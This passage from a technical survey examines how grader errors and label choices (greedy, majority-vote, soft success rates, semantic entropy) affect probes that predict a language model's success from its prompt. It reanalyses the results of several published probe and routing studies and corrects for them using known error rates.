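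A wrong reference answer is worse. The grader rejects every correct response to that prompt, so b(x) = 1, and accepts any wrong response that matches the reference. If the model is right 80% of the time and half of its wrong answers match the faulty reference, q is 0.10. The same fault affects every sample for the prompt, so their grades are consistent and the soft label looks trustworthy.

A grader's average error rate doesn't show whether its errors are random or concentrated on particular prompts. A false-reject rate of 10% could come from a grader that randomly rejects one correct response in ten, or from a benchmark where one reference in ten is wrong. The labels look the same with one response per prompt, but 50 responses per prompt reveal the difference on prompts that the model always gets right. The random grader gives nearly all of these prompts soft labels around 0.90. The faulty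 references give nine in ten a label of 1 and the rest a label of 0, provided no response matches a wrong reference. Prompts where all the responses agree and are all graded incorrect are therefore good candidates for a check by hand, though the model may simply be wrong.

Language-model judges add errors of their own. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) replaced reference answers with incorrect ones and asked judges to grade against them. Reliability dropped sharply because the judges fell back on what they had learned in training. This might prevent a bad reference from producing wrong labels, but it also means that a judge can override a good reference when what it learned is wrong. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) describes a related failure in which a judge first answers the question itself, gets it wrong, and then penalizes correct responses because it uses its own answer as the reference.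 In both cases, the error rate depends on how accurately the judge can answer questions on the topic.

*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* proves that prompt-dependent errors preserve the ranking if their rates vary only with p and are highest near p = 0.5, and if false rejects never become more common relative to false accepts as p rises. These conditions are plausible for human annotators, who hesitate over borderline cases, but not for missing aliases, which depend on who compiled the answer list.

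The paper's second positive result covers a grader that, on any given prompt, errs equally often in both directions and less than half the time. Then q stays on the same side of 0.5 as p, so the best yes-or-no predictions don't change. The ranking of prompts can still change if error rates differ between them. For example, a prompt with p = 0.9 and a 40% error rate in each direction has q = 0.58, which ranks it below a prompt with p = 0.7 and no grader errors.

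### How a probe comes to predict the grader

Suppose half the prompts ask for a number and half ask for a name that people write in several ways. The model answers correctly with probability p = 0.6 on every prompt, so there are no differences in its success rate to predict. The grader is perfect on numbers but rejects half of the correct names, so it marks answers correct with probability q = 0.6 for numbers and 0.3 for names. A probe can predict this difference in q just by detecting which kind of answer the prompt asks for.

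| Label | Best AUROC, error-free grader | Best AUROC, faulty grader |
|---|---|---|
| One sampled response | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| At least 25 of 49 responses marked correct | 0.50 | 0.96 |

The probe's score rose even though the labels got worse. Sampling more responses made the problem worse, because it removed the random noise and left labels that mostly reflected the grader's systematic error. A held-out test set labeled by the same grader would not reveal the problem, since its labels contain the same error. The probe would score 0.50 against human labels.

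Response length can cause this kind of shared error. Santilli and colleagues compared eight uncertainty methods under seven graders, using four models and four question-answering datasets. Several of the graders that measured word overlap with the reference favored short responses. Under the overlap and text-similarity graders, response length alone was competitive with real methods as an uncertainty score. Under language-model judges, which agreed better with human annotators, length ranked last. They also show that AUROC is too high if the grader tends to wrongly accept answers that the method is confident about, and too low in the opposite case.

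Their probes read the last token of the answer, so they could pick up length directly. A pre-generation probe can't, but it could often infer length from the prompt, because a question asking for an explanation and one asking for a date are easy to tell apart in a hidden state. Judging by meaning instead of word overlap removes this shortcut, but a judge that scores a certain style higher could create another.

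Grading errors can also change which predictor looks better. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, Feng, Zhang and Chen (2026) asked two models to state their confidence in their own answers. They then used exact-match labels to choose between the raw confidence and several alternatives, mostly recalibrated versions of it. On 141 held-out answers, the chosen options had a Brier score 0.239 better than raw confidence according to exact match, but 0.103 worse according to human labels.

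The algebra also applies to probes. If two predictors output u and v for a response whose true outcome is Y and whose grade is s, the grading error shifts the difference in their squared errors by −2(u − v)(s − Y). In one of Feng and colleagues' cases, a recalibrated rule gave 0.72 and raw confidence gave 1.00 to a correct answer that exact match marked wrong. The squared error of raw confidence was 0.08 lower than the rule's against the true outcome but 0.48 higher against the grade. False rejects always favor the less confident predictor. If both predictors give a response the same output, a grading error doesn't change the difference between them.

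At a cutoff of 0.8, the rules chosen with exact match accepted 57.4 fewer correct answers per 100 than raw confidence and rejected only 7.8 more wrong ones. Repeating the procedure on new questions gave a much smaller effect. The Brier difference under human labels was 0.017 in the same direction, with an interval that included zero. The reversal is a real possibility, but this evidence doesn't show that it is common.

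### Correcting for known error rates

Solving the first formula of this section for p gives

p = (q − a) / (1 − a − b).

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, published in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test. It turns 0.73 back into 0.80. For a whole test set, q is the share of responses the grader marks correct and p is the corrected success rate.

The correction is less useful for single prompts. With a = 0.05 and b = 0.10, ten accepted responses out of ten give a corrected label of 1.12, and none out of ten gives −0.06. Clipping these labels to [0, 1] reintroduces some bias. The correction also multiplies the variance of each label by 1/0.85², or 1.38. Since it applies the same increasing linear function to every label, it can't change the order of the prompts or a probe's AUROC. Applying it to the probe's outputs after training is a simpler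 way to restore calibration.

Recent work on language-model judges mainly addresses the need to estimate a and b as well. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates both from a human-labeled calibration set, derives a confidence interval for the corrected rate, and gives a way to allocate the calibration labels that shortens the interval. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) works out how the estimate behaves in large samples when the calibration and test sets are independent.

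*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applies this correction to GPT-5.4's judgments of whether pairs of items from scientific peer reviews were similar. In a calibration set of 164 pairs, GPT-5.4 rejected 9 of the 70 truly similar pairs (the false-reject rate) and accepted 3 of the 94 others (the false-accept rate). With only 70 similar pairs, the false-reject rate has a standard error of about 0.04. The study's confidence intervals account for this uncertainty by redrawing both rates in each of 10,000 simulated repetitions. The correction still assumes that the two rates hold across all 65,704 pairs in the full set.

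That assumption can fail in several ways:

- If a + b is close to 1, the denominator is close to 0. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction then becomes unstable and its intervals can widen sharply. At 1 − a − b = 0.2, an error of 0.02 in q becomes an error of 0.10 in p.
- Reusing a calibration set for a different model assumes that the judge makes the same mistakes on both models' responses, which the same paper calls judge invariance.
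- A grader that never reports the behavior leaves nothing to correct. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of agent conversations in which a judge reported a rate of 0%, and argues that this sets no bound on the true rate without human data.
- Error rates measured on one kind of unit may not apply to another. *Catching One in Five* had the judge's recall for patterns of failure but needed it for single conversation turns, so its corrected figures are only illustrations.

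*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* also considers PPI++, an alternative that does not assume constant error rates. PPI++ starts from the human average on a checked subset and adds λ times the difference between the judge's average on the full test set and its average on the subset, with λ chosen to reduce variance. Suppose humans find 70% of the checked responses correct, and the judge accepts 62% of those responses and 65% of the full set. With λ = 1, the estimate is 73%. The judge's errors can follow any pattern, as long as the checked responses are a random sample of the test set.

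Both methods correct errors only on average. If a prompt's reference answer is wrong, the grader may fail every response even though the true p is 1, and the Rogan–Gladen correction then changes the label from 0 to −0.06. Estimating separate error rates for names, numbers and dates would help if the errors differ mainly between those groups. Individual bad references have to be fixed, or graded with a method that can accept a correct answer that doesn't match the reference. Feng and colleagues built a grader that handles mismatched answers by consulting evidence retrieved using only the question. It uses the same evidence for all answers to a question, so bad evidence could still make the grades wrong for every sample from that prompt.

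### Correcting the training

A noise-corrected loss equals, on average, the loss on error-free labels. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* credits Natarajan and colleagues (2013) with a version that works for any loss when the error rates are constant. Because cross-entropy is linear in the target, applying this correction to it is the same as training on Rogan–Gladen labels, where a grade of 1 becomes 1.12 and a grade of 0 becomes −0.06. These targets fall outside the range from 0 to 1, so the loss on a single prompt has no lower limit. A probe with more weights than training prompts can then lower its training loss indefinitely, so it needs a penalty on large weights. Fitting a + (1 − a − b) times the probe's sigmoid output to the original grades avoids the problem.

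All of this may be unnecessary if only the ranking matters. *On Symmetric Losses for Learning from Corrupted Labels* (2019) describes how to train for AUROC directly without knowing how many labels are wrong, again provided that the errors don't depend on the prompt within each true class.

Menon and colleagues also show how to estimate constant error rates without clean labels. If some prompts have p = 0 and others have p = 1, the lowest q is a and the highest is 1 − b. The model that estimates q has to be flexible, since an ordinary linear probe can output values close to 1 whatever b is. This method also fails when error rates depend on the prompt. For example, a few easy questions with complete answer lists would have q near 1, so the estimate of b would be close to 0.

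Ushio and colleagues estimate the best possible AUROC under a weaker assumption than constant error rates. They assume that the flawed soft labels keep the prompts in the right order, apart from some added noise. They then use a set of ordinary 0-or-1 labels to fit an increasing curve that maps the soft labels back to probabilities. In a probe study, those 0-or-1 labels could be human verdicts on one response per prompt. The method doesn't cover errors that scramble the order of the prompts.

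### Human-checked subsets and dropped prompts

Checking part of the test set by hand is the most direct way to find out whether a probe predicts the model's behavior or the grader's labels. It needs few assumptions about the automatic grader, but the subset has to represent the whole test set. Feng and colleagues labeled 400 of 998 answers. They included all 167 where their grader disagreed with at least one of three others, plus 233 drawn at random from the remaining 831, each weighted by 831/233 (about 3.6). This focused the hand labeling on doubtful cases without overcounting them. Checking only the disagreements would have produced a much harder test set than the real one.

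Human labels contain errors too. The two annotators in that study disagreed on 44 answers, and a third annotator settled them. Small subsets also give imprecise scores. With 100 correct and 100 incorrect responses, if the AUROC is between 0.84 and 0.90, its 95% confidence interval is about 0.1 wide.

Feng and colleagues point out that averaging a language-model judge's verdicts over several runs reduces the variation between runs but does not change the systematic error.

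Researchers can also drop prompts on which the grader is unsure or several graders disagree. The remaining labels are cleaner, but they cover a different population of prompts. In Feng and colleagues' development data, 79–89% of the answers that judges marked "cannot judge" were correct, so discarding them removes mostly successes. That verdict was also among the least repeatable, so a second run could drop different prompts. If the dropped prompts mostly have p near 0.5, the highest score a probe can reach also rises. A deployed probe still has to score prompts like these, so researchers should report the share they dropped alongside any result on the filtered set, and preferably the probe's score on a human-checked sample of the dropped prompts.

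## Probe studies and the labels they chose

Studies that predict a model's behavior from the prompt use between one and fifty responses per prompt, and their graders range from string comparison to unit tests. *No Answer Needed* (Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues, 2025) used one greedy answer to each question. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) graded one answer and drew ten more to measure how much the answers varied. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) built three labels from the responses of two models.

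| Study | Models and prompts | Responses per prompt | Grader | Label | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kadavath and colleagues | 52B model, TriviaQA | 30 at T = 1 | String comparison | Soft in training, cut at 0.5 in testing | 0.864 |
| Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues | Six models, 7B to 70B, TriviaQA | 1 at T = 0 | Comparison with a reference answer | Greedy | 0.734–0.826 |
| Di Cicco | Qwen3-4B, 444 coding tasks | 1, temperature not reported | Unit tests | One response | 0.881 |
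| Lugoloobi and colleagues | Qwen2.5 models, GPT-OSS-20B and others, math and code | 1 greedy, and 5 or 50 at T = 0.2 to 1 | Answer parser (math) | Greedy, majority of 5, pass@5, success rate | 0.64–0.91 (first three) |
| Phillips and colleagues | Four models, 3B to 8B, TriviaQA | 1 at T = 0.1 and 10 at T = 1 | Language-model judge | Correctness, and high or low entropy | 0.750–0.888 (correctness probe) |
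| Pishehvar and colleagues | Gemma-3 1B and 12B, GSM8K | 10 at T = 0.7 | Answer match | Three comparisons of two models | 0.639–0.871 (entropy, not a probe) |

The scores come from different models, prompts and labels, so they don't rank the methods.

### Thirty responses per question

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues graded TriviaQA answers by comparing strings, so a correct answer in an unexpected format could count as wrong. To reduce this risk, they began each prompt with ten other questions and their answers, and the model then nearly always used the right format. A question with 20 correct answers out of 30 became 20 training rows labeled "I know" and 10 labeled "I don't know". Under cross-entropy loss, this is equivalent to one soft label of 0.67.

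They then fine-tuned the whole model along with the new output that makes the prediction. Fine-tuning can change the hidden states, so the AUROC of 0.864 doesn't show how much a linear probe could have read from the original model.

For testing, they labeled each question 1 if its success rate was above 0.5 and 0 otherwise. If p(x) = 0.6, the correct label is 1, but the model gives 15 or fewer correct answers out of 30 about 18% of the time. Exact ties, which count as 0, make up nearly half of those cases. At p = 0.7, the chance of a wrong label is under 2%. Even with these labeling errors, a perfect predictor would reach an AUROC of 0.98 if p were spread evenly between 0 and 1, so most of the gap between 0.864 and 1 probably comes from the predictor.

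Thirty samples don't separate knowledge from lucky guessing. On the composite-integer question, which Kadavath and colleagues mention in a footnote, a model that picked at random, with a 0.74 probability of being right each time, would get the label "I know" more than 99% of the time.

The predictor may instead learn which questions are hard for models in general. Kadavath and colleagues tested this with two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, which had different training data. A's predictor gave an average probability of 0.463 on questions that only A answered correctly and 0.408 on questions that only B answered correctly. B's predictor averaged 0.409 on the first group and 0.477 on the second. The labels therefore contain some information specific to each model, but the effect is small.

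They also fine-tuned each model to predict the other's success. For A's labels, the AUROC was 0.863 whichever model they started from. For B's labels, it was 0.872 starting from B and 0.846 starting from A. A high score against a model's own labels is thus weak evidence that the predictor relies on self-knowledge. A better test is whether it beats a predictor built on another model.

### One greedy answer per question

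Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues put three example questions before each prompt, decoded at temperature 0 and recorded whether the answer was correct. They point out that a single binary label ignores the randomness of generation. Decoding at temperature 0 has almost no randomness, so sampling noise can't explain why their probes scored only 0.734 to 0.826 on TriviaQA. Like all labels from greedy decoding, theirs don't measure how the models behave at temperature 1.

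Their probe takes the average hidden state of the correctly answered questions, μ₁, and of the others, μ₀. It scores a new question by how far its hidden state lies in the direction μ₁ − μ₀. This method holds up well under random grading errors. Let α and β again be the shares of graded positives and negatives with the wrong grade. If the errors are unrelated to the hidden state once the true outcome is fixed, the two averages become (1 − α)μ₁ + αμ₀ and (1 − β)μ₀ + βμ₁. Their difference is

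(1 − α − β)(μ₁ − μ₀),

which is shorter but points in the same direction. Errors that concentrate on certain kinds of question would change the direction. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues don't state their rule for matching answers to references, so it is hard to tell how much of this the TriviaQA labels contain. Their birth-year questions leave less room for such errors, because every answer is a single number.

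They avoided multiple-choice questions to limit lucky guesses, and argue that guessing rarely succeeds when the answer could be any country or year. This holds for uniform guessing, but one of their datasets asks which country won an Olympic event, and a model that always named a frequent winner would do considerably better than uniform guessing.

Some models answered "I don't know" despite instructions to give an answer, and the labels count these responses as wrong. The questions that got this response fall at the far negative end of the probe's direction. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the direction also captures confidence. The labels may have contributed to this result, since the "I don't know" questions helped determine μ₀. A better test would be to compute the direction without these questions, then check where they fall along it. Kazei's separate label for refusals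 allows that kind of comparison.

A logistic regression that used only text embeddings of the question, which are lists of numbers computed by a separate model, predicted the TriviaQA labels better than the probe for five of the six models. For Llama 3.1 8B, it scored 0.852 and the probe scored 0.804. After training on TriviaQA, the probe was usually better on the other datasets. On questions about cities, for example, it scored 0.732 against 0.663 for the same model. A good score within one dataset may therefore come mostly from recognizing topics the model is bad at. Transfer to new datasets is stronger evidence that the hidden state adds useful information.

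The transfer failed on GSM8K, where the TriviaQA direction scored between 0.499 and 0.601. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suggest that models may represent factual and arithmetic correctness differently. But the same direction scored 0.78 to 0.86 on simple sums such as "What is 5 plus 2?", so it does not seem to fail on arithmetic in general.

The GSM8K labels may be part of the explanation. The example answers in the prompt are numbers with no working, and the six models solved only 10.7% to 44.3% of the problems. In Lugoloobi and colleagues' study, Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 68.7% with greedy decoding, presumably because it could write out its steps. The labels in *No Answer Needed* therefore record whether a model can solve a word problem without writing out its steps, and they provide little information about which problems it could solve with working.

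In their learning curves, the probe did as well with 2,560 TriviaQA questions as with the full training set of 48,540. They could have used the same number of responses to sample about 19 answers to each of 2,560 questions at a nonzero temperature. This would have given them soft labels and an estimate of the score ceiling, probably without making the probe much worse.

### One attempt at each coding task

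Unit tests avoid the problem of matching phrasings, but Di Cicco's labels still depend on the limit of 1,024 new tokens per attempt, because most programs cut off at the limit count as failures. Di Cicco doesn't report how many of the 266 failures reached the limit. If many did, the probe was partly predicting which tasks need long responses.

Counting unfinished programs as failures could raise a probe's AUROC. AUROC is an average over the negative examples, here the failures, so the overall value is the average of the AUROCs for each group of failures, weighted by group size. As an invented example, suppose 80 of the failures were unfinished programs and the probe ranked every passing task above all of them. An overall AUROC of 0.881 would then mean an AUROC of 0.83 on the other 186 failures.

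Di Cicco controlled for prompt length by subtracting from each number in the hidden state the part that a linear function of prompt length could predict. The probe still scored 0.842. This control does not rule out an effect of response length, because a short task description can require a long program.

The repair attempts don't show whether the tasks were too hard or the limit was too short for many of the attempts. After each failure, the model saw its code and the error message and tried again, up to four more times, and only 20 of the 266 tasks ever passed. Either explanation could produce that result, since the limit applied to every attempt. Rerunning the unfinished attempts with a higher limit would separate the two.

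Di Cicco also doesn't report the sampling temperature. If he decoded greedily, the ceiling on AUROC is 1 in principle. If he sampled, the ceiling would be 0.833 for pass rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. His AUROC of 0.881 is higher than that, so most tasks would need pass rates close to 0 or 1. That seems likely for code, where a model tends to either have a working approach or lack one, but he could have tested it by having the model attempt every task a second time.

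The reported interval of ±0.008 describes the average over 50 random splits of the same tasks with the same labels, so it doesn't include the uncertainty from having only 444 tasks. A standard approximation of that uncertainty gives an interval about four times as wide.

### Greedy, majority and pass@5 labels for the same models

Lugoloobi and colleagues trained probes on several kinds of label for the same models, which makes their study the most useful of these for comparing labels. They used temperature 0.7 and a 3,000-token limit for Qwen2.5-Math, and temperature 0.2 and a 4,096-token limit for Qwen2.5-Coder. They also sampled fewer responses per problem from GPT-OSS-20B than from the Qwen models. Differences between probes across these models may therefore partly reflect differences in temperature and sampling noise.

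They conclude that greedy success is generally easier to predict than majority success. They tested three models on both, and the average AUROCs clearly support this conclusion only for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B (0.84 for greedy against 0.76 for majority). The order reverses for Qwen2.5-1.5B, as noted earlier, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B shows almost no difference (0.79 against 0.80).

Even the one clear case is weak. Each average gives equal weight to three test sets of very different sizes:

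| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Test problems | AUROC, greedy | AUROC, majority of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 0.837 | 0.838 |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 0.762 | 0.717 |
| AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.911 | 0.712 |

About four-fifths of the gap comes from AIME 2025, a set of 30 hard competition problems. The model solved two of them with greedy decoding and five by majority vote. With greedy decoding, the two solved and 28 unsolved problems form 56 pairs of one solved and one unsolved problem. The probe ordered 51 of these pairs correctly, which gives the 0.911. A different result on one problem could have changed that figure substantially. On MATH, by far the largest set, the two labels are equally predictable.

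The gap in the other direction for Qwen2.5-1.5B has the same weakness. The model solved one AIME problem by majority vote, so the probe's AUROC of 0.931 on AIME depends on where it ranked that problem. With greedy decoding the model solved none, and AUROC is undefined without a positive example. Lugoloobi and colleagues don't explain how the greedy average of 0.68 handles this. If they counted the missing value as 0.5, the other two sets would average about 0.77, close to their average of 0.80 on majority labels. Overall, these results give no good reason to think either label is easier to predict.

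The finding that more reasoning makes GPT-OSS-20B's majority success harder to predict also comes mostly from the AIME problems. They account for most of the linear probe's fall from 0.78 to 0.64 and for the neural network's higher score at high effort.

| GPT-OSS-20B, majority of 5 | Linear probe, low effort | Linear probe, high effort | Neural network, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.848 | 0.855 | 0.823 |
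| GSM8K | 0.767 | 0.680 | 0.610 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.731 | 0.375 | 0.858 |

At high effort the model failed only two of the 30 AIME problems. These two failures account for the network's apparent advantage, and without AIME the linear probe is better on both remaining sets. Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that reasoning changes the hidden states in a way that a nonlinear probe can partly undo. The evidence for that is very weak, and on MATH the linear probe didn't get worse.

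### What five samples can explain

The Spearman correlation does fall on a larger test set, from 0.58 to 0.40 on 2,975 problems from the AMC, a math competition for secondary schools. Lugoloobi and colleagues don't estimate how much of the fall is due to the labels, but their figures are enough for a rough calculation.

The number of samples was the same at every effort level, but GPT-OSS-20B's success rate on these problems rose from 60% at low effort to 78% at medium and 84% at high, so more problems share the top label of 1 at higher effort. These ties lower the Spearman correlation, because a probe gives slightly different scores to problems with the same label.

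In the extreme case where the model solves each problem either always or never, the labels are all 0 or 1. If a share t of them are 1, the Spearman correlation is

(2 × AUROC − 1) · √(3t(1 − t)).

The first factor measures how well the probe separates successes from failures, and the second depends only on how common success is. A probe with an AUROC of 0.84 at every effort level would have correlations of 0.58, 0.49 and 0.44. The reported values are 0.58, 0.50 and 0.40. So ties alone could account for most of the decline, even if the hidden states lost no information.

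On the same AMC problems, the AUROC for majority votes fell from 0.793 to 0.691. AUROC doesn't depend directly on how common success is, so the drop is evidence that a change in the success rate isn't the full explanation. One possible reason is that the remaining failures were increasingly on problems with p near 0.5, where majority votes of five are noisy. Measuring how often the five existing responses to each problem disagree would be enough to check this.

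The AUROC could also have fallen at high effort because the training data contained too few failures. Lugoloobi and colleagues trained the AMC probes on 640 problems. If the success rates there match the overall figures, about 250 of these were failures at low effort and only about 100 at high effort. On the same assumption, the 598 older problems used to train the AIME probes would include about 230 failures at low effort and 22 at high effort. The AUROC held steady on MATH, where the 6,000 training problems would still include about 480 failures at high effort. Training on equal numbers of failures at each effort level would show whether the hidden states become less informative as effort increases.

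Label quality also complicates the comparison with human difficulty. Probes on the same hidden states had a correlation of 0.83 to 0.87 with difficulty scores estimated from large numbers of students' test results, but only 0.40 to 0.64 with the models' success rates. The student scores are finely graded and have little sampling noise, while a success rate estimated from five responses can take only six values. If p were evenly spread, the highest possible correlation with GPT-OSS-20B's labels would be about 0.85, so the probe's 0.58 would be roughly two-thirds of the maximum. Noise therefore explains part of the difference, but it can explain less for the Qwen2.5-Math models, whose probes reached at most 0.64 even with 50 responses per problem.

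For code, Lugoloobi and colleagues used pass@5 labels, and their probes scored between 0.91 for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B and 0.67 for GPT-OSS-20B at medium effort. This label suits a system that generates five programs and can test them all, but it would be misleading for one that generates only one. A predictor based only on which words the task contained scored 0.86 for Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, so most of the probe's success for that model may reflect the type of task.

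Their routing experiment used labels that matched how the router would be scored. For each of five models, they trained a separate probe to predict whether a majority vote of five answers would be correct. They sent each problem to the model with the best balance of predicted success and cost, then scored the result by majority vote of five. On MATH, the router matched the 92% accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B at high effort and cost about 70% less.

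### Agreement as a label

Labels don't have to involve correct answers at all. Semantic entropy measures how much a model's sampled answers differ in meaning. A second model groups answers that imply each other, and if a share s_c of the answers falls in group c, the entropy is

H = −Σ_c s_c log s_c.

Semantic entropy is 0 when all the answers mean the same thing and highest when they all differ in meaning. A semantic entropy probe, which Phillips and colleagues credit to Kossen and colleagues (2024), predicts from the hidden state whether this entropy will be high or low. Its labels need no reference answers, so a missing alias or a wrong reference can't affect them.

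However, entropy doesn't depend on which group of answers is correct. In the toy question about North America, six of the ten answers named the United States, three Canada and one Mexico, which gives H = 0.90 with natural logarithms. If Canada were the correct answer, p(x) would be much lower, but H would still be 0.90. A model that gives the same wrong answer all ten times has H = 0, as does a model that is right all ten times. Drawing a thousand answers wouldn't help, because the model would keep repeating its mistake. A probe that predicted entropy perfectly would therefore assign the lowest risk to the model's most consistent errors.

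Phillips and colleagues call these answers "confidently wrong". For each of three question-answering datasets they used 1,000 questions, split 70:15:15 into training, calibration and test sets. They computed entropy from ten answers at temperature 1 and split it at the training median to get a binary label. For correctness, a language-model judge graded a separate answer at temperature 0.1. They then trained one probe on each label and scored both, along with the entropy itself, on how well they detected wrong answers. The AUROCs on TriviaQA were:

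| Model | Entropy of ten answers | Entropy probe | Correctness probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.723 | 0.813 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.779 | 0.888 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.748 | 0.752 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.729 | 0.750 |

For Qwen3 4B, many questions had entropy near 0, some with correct answers and some with wrong ones. The correctness probe gave these questions a range of scores, and the wrong answers often got higher risk scores. It can do this because its training labels, unlike entropy, distinguish consistent answers that are correct from those that are wrong.

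The correctness probe did at least as well as the entropy probe for every model on TriviaQA and on a medical dataset. The entropy probe did better for three of the four models on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions. With 150 test questions per dataset, many of these differences are within the margin of error. So consistent wrong answers are a weakness of entropy labels, but how much they matter varies by model and topic.

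Consistent errors matter most for a system that must keep its error rate very low. Such a system answers only the questions with the lowest risk scores, and an entropy score gives consistent errors low risk scores. On BioASQ with Ministral 8B, Phillips and colleagues found that a system using entropy-based scores couldn't get its error rate on answered questions below 15% without declining nearly all questions. Combining entropy with the correctness probe helped, even though the entropy of ten answers alone had a higher AUROC (0.811) than the combination (0.791).

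The two temperatures add another mismatch. In the toy case, the correct answer has a 60% chance at temperature 1 but only 12% at temperature 0.1. The entropy would be based on answers that are usually correct, while the graded answer would nearly always be "Canada".

Sampling noise affects entropy labels too. A model that gives a different answer 7% of the time still produces ten matching answers about half the time, so its measured entropy can be 0 in one run and above 0 in the next. Grouping errors also add noise. Pishehvar and colleagues asked for the capital of Australia and got several answers that correctly named Canberra but added different invented details. Their grouping model treated these answers as different in meaning, which pushed the entropy close to its maximum. They fixed this by extracting the short final answer before grouping.

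### Three routing labels from the same responses

A router decides whether to pass a question from a small model to a larger, more expensive one. Pishehvar and colleagues tested entropy as the routing signal on 250 GSM8K problems, with Gemma-3 1B as the small model and Gemma-3 12B as the large one. Computing the entropy takes ten responses from the small model, so it isn't a pre-generation signal, but anyone training a probe for routing would face the same choice of label.

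They defined three labels. The first is 1 if passing the question on would fix the answer, meaning that the small model is wrong and the large one is right. The second is 1 if the small model is wrong. The third concerns the large model alone, and for entropy they score it so that 1 means the large model is wrong. The accuracies they report determine how many problems fall into each group:

| Small model | Large model | Problems | Passing on fixes it | Small model wrong | Large model wrong |
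|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 71 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 50 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 22 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 107 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Entropy had an AUROC of 0.734 on the first label, 0.871 on the second and 0.639 on the third. The responses and entropy values are the same in all three cases, so the choice of label alone makes entropy look like a strong signal on the second and a poor one on the third.

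The 107 problems that both models got wrong explain much of the difference. They count as positives for the second label but as negatives for the first, because using the large model wouldn't have helped. Even a signal that identified the small model's errors perfectly, outputting 1 for wrong and 0 for right, would have an AUROC of only 0.73 on the first label and 0.71 on the third. Entropy's 0.734 on the first label is thus about as good as perfect knowledge of the small model's errors. To do much better, a signal would need information about the large model. Lugoloobi and colleagues' router has such information because it uses a probe for each model.

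Pishehvar and colleagues also compared entropy with the number of calculation steps in the reference solution, a simple measure of difficulty. The step count scored 0.649 on the second label, far below entropy. It scored 0.633 on the third, practically the same as entropy, so entropy seems to provide little information about the large model beyond how hard the problem is. On artificial arithmetic problems, entropy scored 0.830 and 0.867 on the second label in two runs, while a rule that only counted digits and operations scored 0.839 and 0.830. Without that comparison, entropy would have looked about as useful there as on GSM8K.

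Pishehvar and colleagues limited responses to 256 tokens, which may have made some of the GSM8K labels wrong. They mention output that the limit cut off in the middle of a character, and their large model solved only 48.4% of the GSM8K problems, well below the 68.7% that Lugoloobi and colleagues report for the much smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B. They graded their arithmetic problems by the last number in the response. If they did the same for GSM8K, an unfinished solution would be graded on an intermediate figure. Ten unfinished solutions could end in several different figures, so the small model would look both wrong and inconsistent. This would raise entropy's AUROC on the second label for reasons unrelated to whether the model could solve the problem. Counting the responses that reached the limit would show how serious this is.

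The labels also changed with the number of samples. The small model's answer is the one that most of its responses agree on, so more responses tend to improve it. In a separate run on the same problems, its accuracy was 31.2% with three responses, 36.4% with five and 39.2% with ten. Entropy's AUROC on the second label was 0.791, 0.865 and 0.862 for the same numbers of responses. Part of the rise in AUROC from three to five responses may therefore come from different labels rather than a better estimate of entropy.

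## Experiments that compare hard and soft labels

Lugoloobi and colleagues trained probes on both success rates and binary outcomes, but they used a different regression and a different score for each, so their results can't show which label is better to train on. A fair comparison needs two probes that differ only in their training labels and are evaluated on the same test.

*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) compares classifiers trained on hard and soft labels from human annotators who disagree. The hard label is the annotators' most popular choice, and the soft label is the full distribution of their votes. On the image set CIFAR-10H-Hard, accuracy was about the same (78.5% with hard labels, 78.1% with soft), but the soft-trained classifier's probabilities were much closer to the annotators' votes. Their KL divergence, which is 0 for a perfect match, was 0.406 with soft labels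 and 0.596 with hard. On ChaosNLI, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy also rose, from 51.8% with hard labels to 55.3% with soft. Ten sampled responses to a prompt are somewhat like ten annotators' votes, except that the disagreement comes from the model's own randomness.

### Fifteen comparisons on question answering

Miftakhova and Zaytsev ran the most direct comparison for pre-generation probes. They tested five instruction-tuned models on SQuAD, Natural Questions and HotpotQA, which has questions that require combining several facts. Each prompt contains a passage and a question and asks for a short answer. The greedy label is 1 if the greedy answer is wrong. The soft label is the share of wrong answers among ten samples at temperature 1.

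The grader accepts any response that contains the reference answer. It also accepts a response if ROUGE-L, an order-sensitive measure of word overlap, is above 0.6 and an entailment model (one trained to predict whether one text implies another) gives a similarity above 0.85.

Their main probe reads more than the prompt-final hidden state. It gives the hidden state hⱼ of each prompt token the weight

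αⱼ = exp(q · hⱼ) / Σₖ exp(q · hₖ),

averages the states with these weights and passes the result to a logistic regression. The vector q is learned along with the regression. Both versions of this attention probe use cross-entropy loss. Miftakhova and Zaytsev report AUROC multiplied by 100, so 50 is chance:

| Greedy → soft labels | SQuAD | Natural Questions | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 65.39 → 69.24 | 62.79 → 66.30 | 54.41 → 62.53 |
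| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.95 → 80.15 | 68.98 → 71.18 | 58.10 → 58.79 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 85.19 → 85.66 | 78.97 → 81.52 | 74.84 → 74.84 |
| Llama-2-7B | 73.93 → 77.01 | 72.94 → 74.13 | 60.13 → 65.48 |
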